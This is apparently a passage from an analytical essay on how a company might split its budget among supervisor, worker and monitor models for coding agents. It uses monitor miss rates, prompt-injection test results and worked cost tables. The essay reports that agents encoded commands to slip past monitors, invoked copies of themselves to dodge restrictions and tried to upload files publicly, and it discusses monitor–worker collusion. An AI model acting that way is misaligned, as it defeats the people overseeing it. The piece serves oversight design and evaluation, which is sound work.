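Advice about which model to use also goes out of date quickly. In August 2026, Lehrburger listed Claude Fable 5 at ten times the price of Haiku 4.5, while their successors' prices differ by a factor of 80 on short prompts. The savings Anthropic reported in April for its adviser therefore don't apply to today's models.

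### Monitors over coding agents

Nearly all of these figures measure how often agents succeed and what they cost. Evidence about oversight comes mainly from the monitors that OpenAI and Anthropic run over coding agents, and the two companies have made opposite choices about how strong the monitor model should be.

OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, including everything the agents saw, did and reasoned. Anthropic's auto mode, by contrast, used the mid-priced Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check agents that could run on the stronger Opus 4.6.

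| | OpenAI's internal monitor | Anthropic's auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Evidence it reads | The full transcript, including reasoning | The user's messages and the agent's actions |
| Coverage | 99.9% of internal coding traffic | Actions not already on a list of safe ones |
| Timing | People review serious cases within 30 minutes | The check comes before the action |
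| Published evidence of accuracy | It flagged every case that employees had reported | 0.4% false alarms and 17% misses |

Timing probably explains much of the difference in strength. A check that holds up the agent has to be quick, while a later review can use a slower model.

OpenAI's monitor found agents that encoded their commands to get past monitors, called other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet, but it found no sabotage or scheming. Critics objected that a scheming model might not report its own copies. An OpenAI researcher agreed that collusion was a concern but thought the strongest model was still the best monitor, because the main problem so far was agents going too far to complete a task or appear to have completed it. OpenAI also runs several different monitors, including older models, on each transcript.

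That defence fits the misconduct OpenAI has found, since an agent rushing to finish has no particular reason to expect its monitor's help. It is less effective against mistakes that the agent and monitor share, and older models from the same company may add only limited variety. Catching everything that employees reported is an easy test, because it leaves out whatever both the employees and the monitor missed. OpenAI's researcher called attacking the monitor to find its weaknesses a high priority.

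Anthropic has published more about its monitor's errors. The monitor was worse at recognising actions that went beyond the user's wishes when it could read the agent's messages and tool results. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic doesn't report trying a stronger model as the monitor, so it is unclear whether one would have made fewer mistakes about what the user had authorised.

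Better evidence did help the checker catch attacks. For tests that Anthropic reported in August 2026, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding transcripts. Anthropic then strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising examples.

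In another test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each, using instructions hidden in material that the agents read. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with auto mode off, so the monitor had almost nothing left to stop, and the result is better evidence about the workers than about the monitor. The effect of a monitor was clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI's own automatic review cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 19.03% to 5.83%. The test isn't a fair ranking of the two products, because developers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model and the test left out the protections in both companies' own browser tools.

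Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved the actions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The same data suggest that people's attention might do more good when they review plans than when they review individual actions. Users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude shows them. They may often reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous, but they do seem to read the plans. The billing company could have its engineer read the supervisor's plan before a thousand workers act on it.

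More figures may follow, because *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, proposes that AI companies publish measures of how well they oversee their agents. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own oversight, and the company plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such measures.

### When the written reasoning tells less

Monitors may learn less from the written reasoning of the newest models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Upgrading the worker can therefore make it harder to monitor, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

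Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models. It has found it difficult to explain their mechanisms completely, and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are proving more practical, and Anthropic runs monitors based on them in production. Lindsey, whose team builds the tools, judges that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but gives no miss rate to compare with those of ordinary monitors.

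A company that rents its models usually can't use probes or these tools, but it can still choose a monitor that depends less on written reasoning. If workers write down less of their reasoning, a monitor like OpenAI's loses some of its evidence, but auto mode's checker is unaffected because it never reads the reasoning. For the billing team, complete logs of commands and file changes would stay useful through several generations of workers.

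## Four allocations of one budget, worked through

Suppose the billing company can spend an average of $0.50 on models for each task. We can use the formula for unnoticed bad outcomes to compare different ways of spending it. All the inputs are illustrative, because no study has measured them together in one system.

| Role | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | $0.02 | $0.17 |
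| Worker | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| Monitor | $0.02 | $0.20 |

The strong worker costs about six times as much as the strong supervisor, similar to the ratio between executors and planners in AgentCARD. The tenfold gap between workers is smaller than the 80-fold gap between Anthropic's Fable and Haiku but larger than the gap at OpenAI, where GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much as GPT-6 Sol.

With a weak supervisor and weak workers, 4% of tasks end badly. A strong supervisor alone lowers this to 2%, strong workers alone to 1.5%, and both together to 1%. The weak monitor misses 40% of bad outcomes and the strong monitor misses 15%. Two-stage monitoring misses 23.5% and costs about $0.06.

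That last price is plausible. In *StepShield* (2026), a free pattern-matching check settled 74.2% of the steps in agents' work, and a language model judged the other 25.8%. If the company's weak monitor sent 25.8% of transcripts to the second stage, two-stage monitoring would cost about $0.07.

### The ranking

| Team | Supervisor | Workers | Monitoring | Cost per task | Bad outcomes per 1,000 tasks | Unnoticed |
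|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | $0.14 | 40 | 16 |
| Strong-oversight | Strong | Weak | Strong | $0.47 | 20 | 3 |
| Worker-first | Weak | Strong on 20% of tasks | Strong | $0.50 | 35 | 5.25 |
| Two-stage | Strong | Strong on about 18.5% of tasks | Two-stage | $0.50 | 18 | 4.3 |

For example, the worker-first team has 32 bad outcomes in the 800 tasks that weak workers do and 3 in the other 200. Its monitor misses 15% of those 35, or 5.25.

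The strong-oversight team does best because upgrading its supervisor and monitor costs much less than upgrading its workers. Starting from the all-weak team, two-stage monitoring adds 4 cents and cuts unnoticed bad outcomes from 16 to 9.4. A strong supervisor adds 15 cents and halves that to 4.7. Having the strong monitor read everything adds another 14 cents and lowers it to 3. The two-stage team instead spends about 17 cents on strong workers for some tasks, which only lowers it from 4.7 to 4.3. A company with a smaller budget can stop partway, for instance after adding the strong supervisor, when the total is $0.33 and 4.7 bad outcomes go unnoticed.

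The two-stage team has slightly fewer bad outcomes in total, so it is the better choice for a company that cares only about finishing tasks correctly.

Always using the strongest model can fail badly on a small budget. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared ways of dividing a budget among models, repeated attempts and checking. On one set of maths problems, always using the strongest model scored about 12 percentage points lower on average than the best division. The smallest budgets were too small for even one attempt by that model, so no answer was submitted.

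So far the strong workers have received a random selection of tasks. If the company could instead give them the tasks that account for half the bad outcomes, the two-stage team would let 3.5 through and the worker-first team 4.1. To match the strong-oversight team's 3, the two-stage team would need to give its strong workers the tasks that account for 72% of the bad outcomes, and the worker-first team 80%.

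### What would reverse the ranking

The strong-oversight team's lead depends on the strong supervisor halving the rate of bad outcomes. If the supervisor cuts the rate only from 4% to 3.5%, the team lets 5.25 bad outcomes through and ties with the worker-first team. This could easily happen, since on AgentCARD's financial questions a stronger planner brought no improvement with one pair of models and lowered accuracy with another.

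The monitor may also share the supervisor's errors, especially if both are the same model. If it therefore misses 40% of bad outcomes, the strong-oversight team lets 8 through and the two-stage team slightly more. The worker-first team then does best, because its supervisor is a different model. (Its strong workers might share the monitor's errors too, but they cause only 3 of its 35 bad outcomes.)

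The strong-oversight and worker-first teams tie when shared errors raise the monitor's miss rate to about 26%, and a few such errors are enough. If the monitor misses every bad outcome that the supervisor caused and 15% of the others, its overall miss rate reaches 26% once the supervisor causes 13% of the bad outcomes, which is fewer than 3 of the 20.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that when two copies of Mistral Small 24B worked in sequence, both failed in 90.0% of the jobs where at least one did. Using a different model as the second agent significantly reduced this overlap, but choosing one from another company made no significant further difference. The second agent was continuing the work, not checking it, so a monitor's failures might overlap less with the supervisor's. Still, the company should avoid using the same model as supervisor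 and monitor if it has a comparable alternative.

The budget has also left out the engineers' time. The table adds the cost of reviewing false alarms to the cost per task, using the earlier false alarm rates of 10% for the weak monitor, 5% for the strong one and 1% for two-stage monitoring.

| Team | Free reviews | $2 per false alarm | $10 per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-weak | $0.14 | $0.33 | $1.10 |
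| Strong-oversight | $0.47 | $0.57 | $0.96 |
| Worker-first | $0.50 | $0.60 | $0.98 |
| Two-stage | $0.50 | $0.52 | $0.59 |
| Two-stage, weak workers only | $0.33 | $0.35 | $0.43 |

The strong-oversight team exceeds the budget once a false alarm costs more than about 61 cents. At $2 per false alarm, the company could keep the strong supervisor and weak workers, have the strong monitor read 69% of transcripts directly, and use two-stage monitoring for the rest. That would cost $0.50 and let 3.5 bad outcomes through. At $10, the all-weak team becomes the most expensive, and the only team in the table that fits the budget is the two-stage team with weak workers, which lets 4.7 bad outcomes through.

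Two dollars is a low estimate, since it pays for about a minute and a half of an engineer who costs $75 an hour. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated checks on American food-benefit cases and assumed five minutes per flag, which would cost $6.25 at the engineer's rate. Sending reviewers to high-risk cases without telling them what to look for cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags that identified a possible mistake. So it's worth having the monitor specify what looks wrong. The simulated flags were right 80% of the time, though, compared with only about a quarter of the strong-oversight team's alarms.

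Long transcripts can also make the strong-oversight team too expensive. It stays within $0.50 only if a strong reading costs no more than $0.23. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, $0.23 covers a transcript of about 24,000 tokens and a short verdict. The billing team's 60,000-token transcripts cost $0.52 each to read, which would raise the strong-oversight team's cost to $0.79 even if false alarms cost nothing.

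### Tasks that need a strong worker

Some tasks are too hard for a weak worker. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested this on 90 tasks in Android phone apps. Their system has five agents, including a planner and an agent that looks at the screen and decides what to do next.

| Agents using the strong model | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
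| All five | 78.9% | $1.26 |
| Only the one that decides the next action | 79.4% | $1.12 |
| None | 10.0% | $0.32 |

The weak model was Qwen3-VL-8B, which is very small, so a mid-priced model might have done better. But a strong planner added nothing, and the system mostly failed without a strong model choosing the actions. The cheapest version also cost more per completed task, at $3.20 compared with $1.41 when only the deciding agent was strong.

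Suppose weak workers fail on 30% of the billing company's hard tasks, whichever model supervises them. The strong-oversight team would then let 45 bad outcomes through per thousand tasks. The company can pay for a strong worker on every task with a budget of $1.50, but not with $0.50. The table assumes that strong workers fail as rarely on these tasks as in the earlier example.

| Supervisor | Monitoring | Cost per task | Unnoticed per 1,000 tasks |
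|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | $1.04 | 6 |
| Weak | Two-stage | $1.08 | 3.5 |
| Strong | Weak | $1.19 | 4 |
| Weak | Strong | $1.22 | 2.25 |
| Strong | Two-stage | $1.23 | 2.35 |
| Strong | Strong | $1.37 | 1.5 |

The company can now use strong models in all three roles. Upgrading the supervisor and monitor adds 33 cents, about a third of the $1.04 bill, and prevents three quarters of the unnoticed bad outcomes. With weak workers, the same upgrades more than triple the bill. The remaining 13 cents per task would cover reviewing false alarms at up to about $2.60 each. If a false alarm costs $10, the company should switch to two-stage monitoring, which brings the total to $1.33 and lets 2.35 bad outcomes through unnoticed.

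Using strong models in every role is much harder to justify on ordinary tasks. Compared with the strong-oversight team, it costs $900 more per thousand tasks and prevents 1.5 more unnoticed bad outcomes, or $600 for each one prevented. It prevents 10 more bad outcomes in total, noticed and unnoticed, so the upgrade may be easier to justify if repairs are expensive.

These figures also depend on the assumption that strong workers' mistakes are as easy to catch as weak workers' mistakes, which may be too optimistic. When Iyengar compared programs by 17 models on one benchmark, the original tests passed 1.5% of the faulty programs by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. If strong workers doubled the strong monitor's miss rate to 30%, the $1.37 team would let 3 bad outcomes through per thousand tasks, which is no better than the $0.47 team's result on ordinary work.

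### Measuring the inputs

A company needs to pick the best team, which is easier than predicting each team's exact results. Iyengar's method uses a small labelled trial to choose how to divide the budget. On new tasks it came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best choice, whereas every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. In one test, its worst forecast of success was off by 11.1 points on average, but its choices lost only 0.54 points because most of the error affected every option equally. Assuming that errors were independent made its choices worse. The success rates in these tests often differed by many points, so a company comparing failure rates of 2% and 4% will need more data.

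The company could measure its own system as follows.

1. Define a bad outcome by the result as well as the transcript. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), at least one of several checks flagged 55 of 107 sessions, but the check on execution traces flagged only 6.

2. Try all four combinations of weak and strong supervisors and workers on similar tasks, and record their costs and bad outcomes. To have a good chance of telling a 2% failure rate from a 4% one, each combination needs about 1,100 tasks. At the prices above, the supervisors and workers would cost about $2,800 in total, but much of this can be work that the company needed anyway.

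3. Plant known faults in the workers' output and the supervisor's instructions, and count the misses separately. If the monitor misses 15 of 100, its true miss rate is probably between 9% and 23%, just under the 26% at which the strong-oversight team loses its lead. Some transcripts should contain two faults. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported a particular violation in 93% of trading records when it was the only fault and in 30% when there was another. An engineer who repaired only the reported fault would often leave one behind.

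4. Don't tell the monitor that the team is reliable. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model reviewed drafts by an author that made errors 30% of the time. When its instructions gave the rate as 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. With the true rate, it always checked and no wrong figures got through.

5. Have engineers label the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the others without seeing the monitor's verdicts. If they read all the flagged transcripts and a tenth of the rest, each unflagged one should count ten times. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses this kind of weighting to check its AI judges, although it samples only ten cases per judge.

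6. Time the reviews, including during busy periods. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes tracking how long people take to review and fix problems that monitors have correctly flagged, because a surge of flags can overwhelm them. Because reviewers tire, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that sending them every action is less safe than sending them some.

7. Recalculate the ranking with the high and low estimate of each input. If the best team changes, collect more data on the input responsible. Repeat the planted-fault test whenever a model changes.

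Once the system is running, the company can estimate its rate of bad outcomes from how often the monitor raises an alarm. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction for the judge's errors. With flag rate *r*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*, it becomes

$$p = \frac{r-f}{1-m-f}$$

If the strong monitor flags 6.6% of transcripts, *p* = (0.066 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.15 − 0.05) = 2%. This estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate is 4%, 3.2% of tasks end badly, and if it is 6%, only 0.8% do. Measuring the false alarm rate to within one point takes about 1,800 harmless transcripts. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled cases give an estimate with a range ten points wide, which is far too wide here. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) similarly finds that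 48 labelled cases per system are too few for a precise corrected comparison. A company with only a few hundred labels can still use changes in the flag rate as a warning, but it shouldn't rely on the corrected figure to choose between teams.
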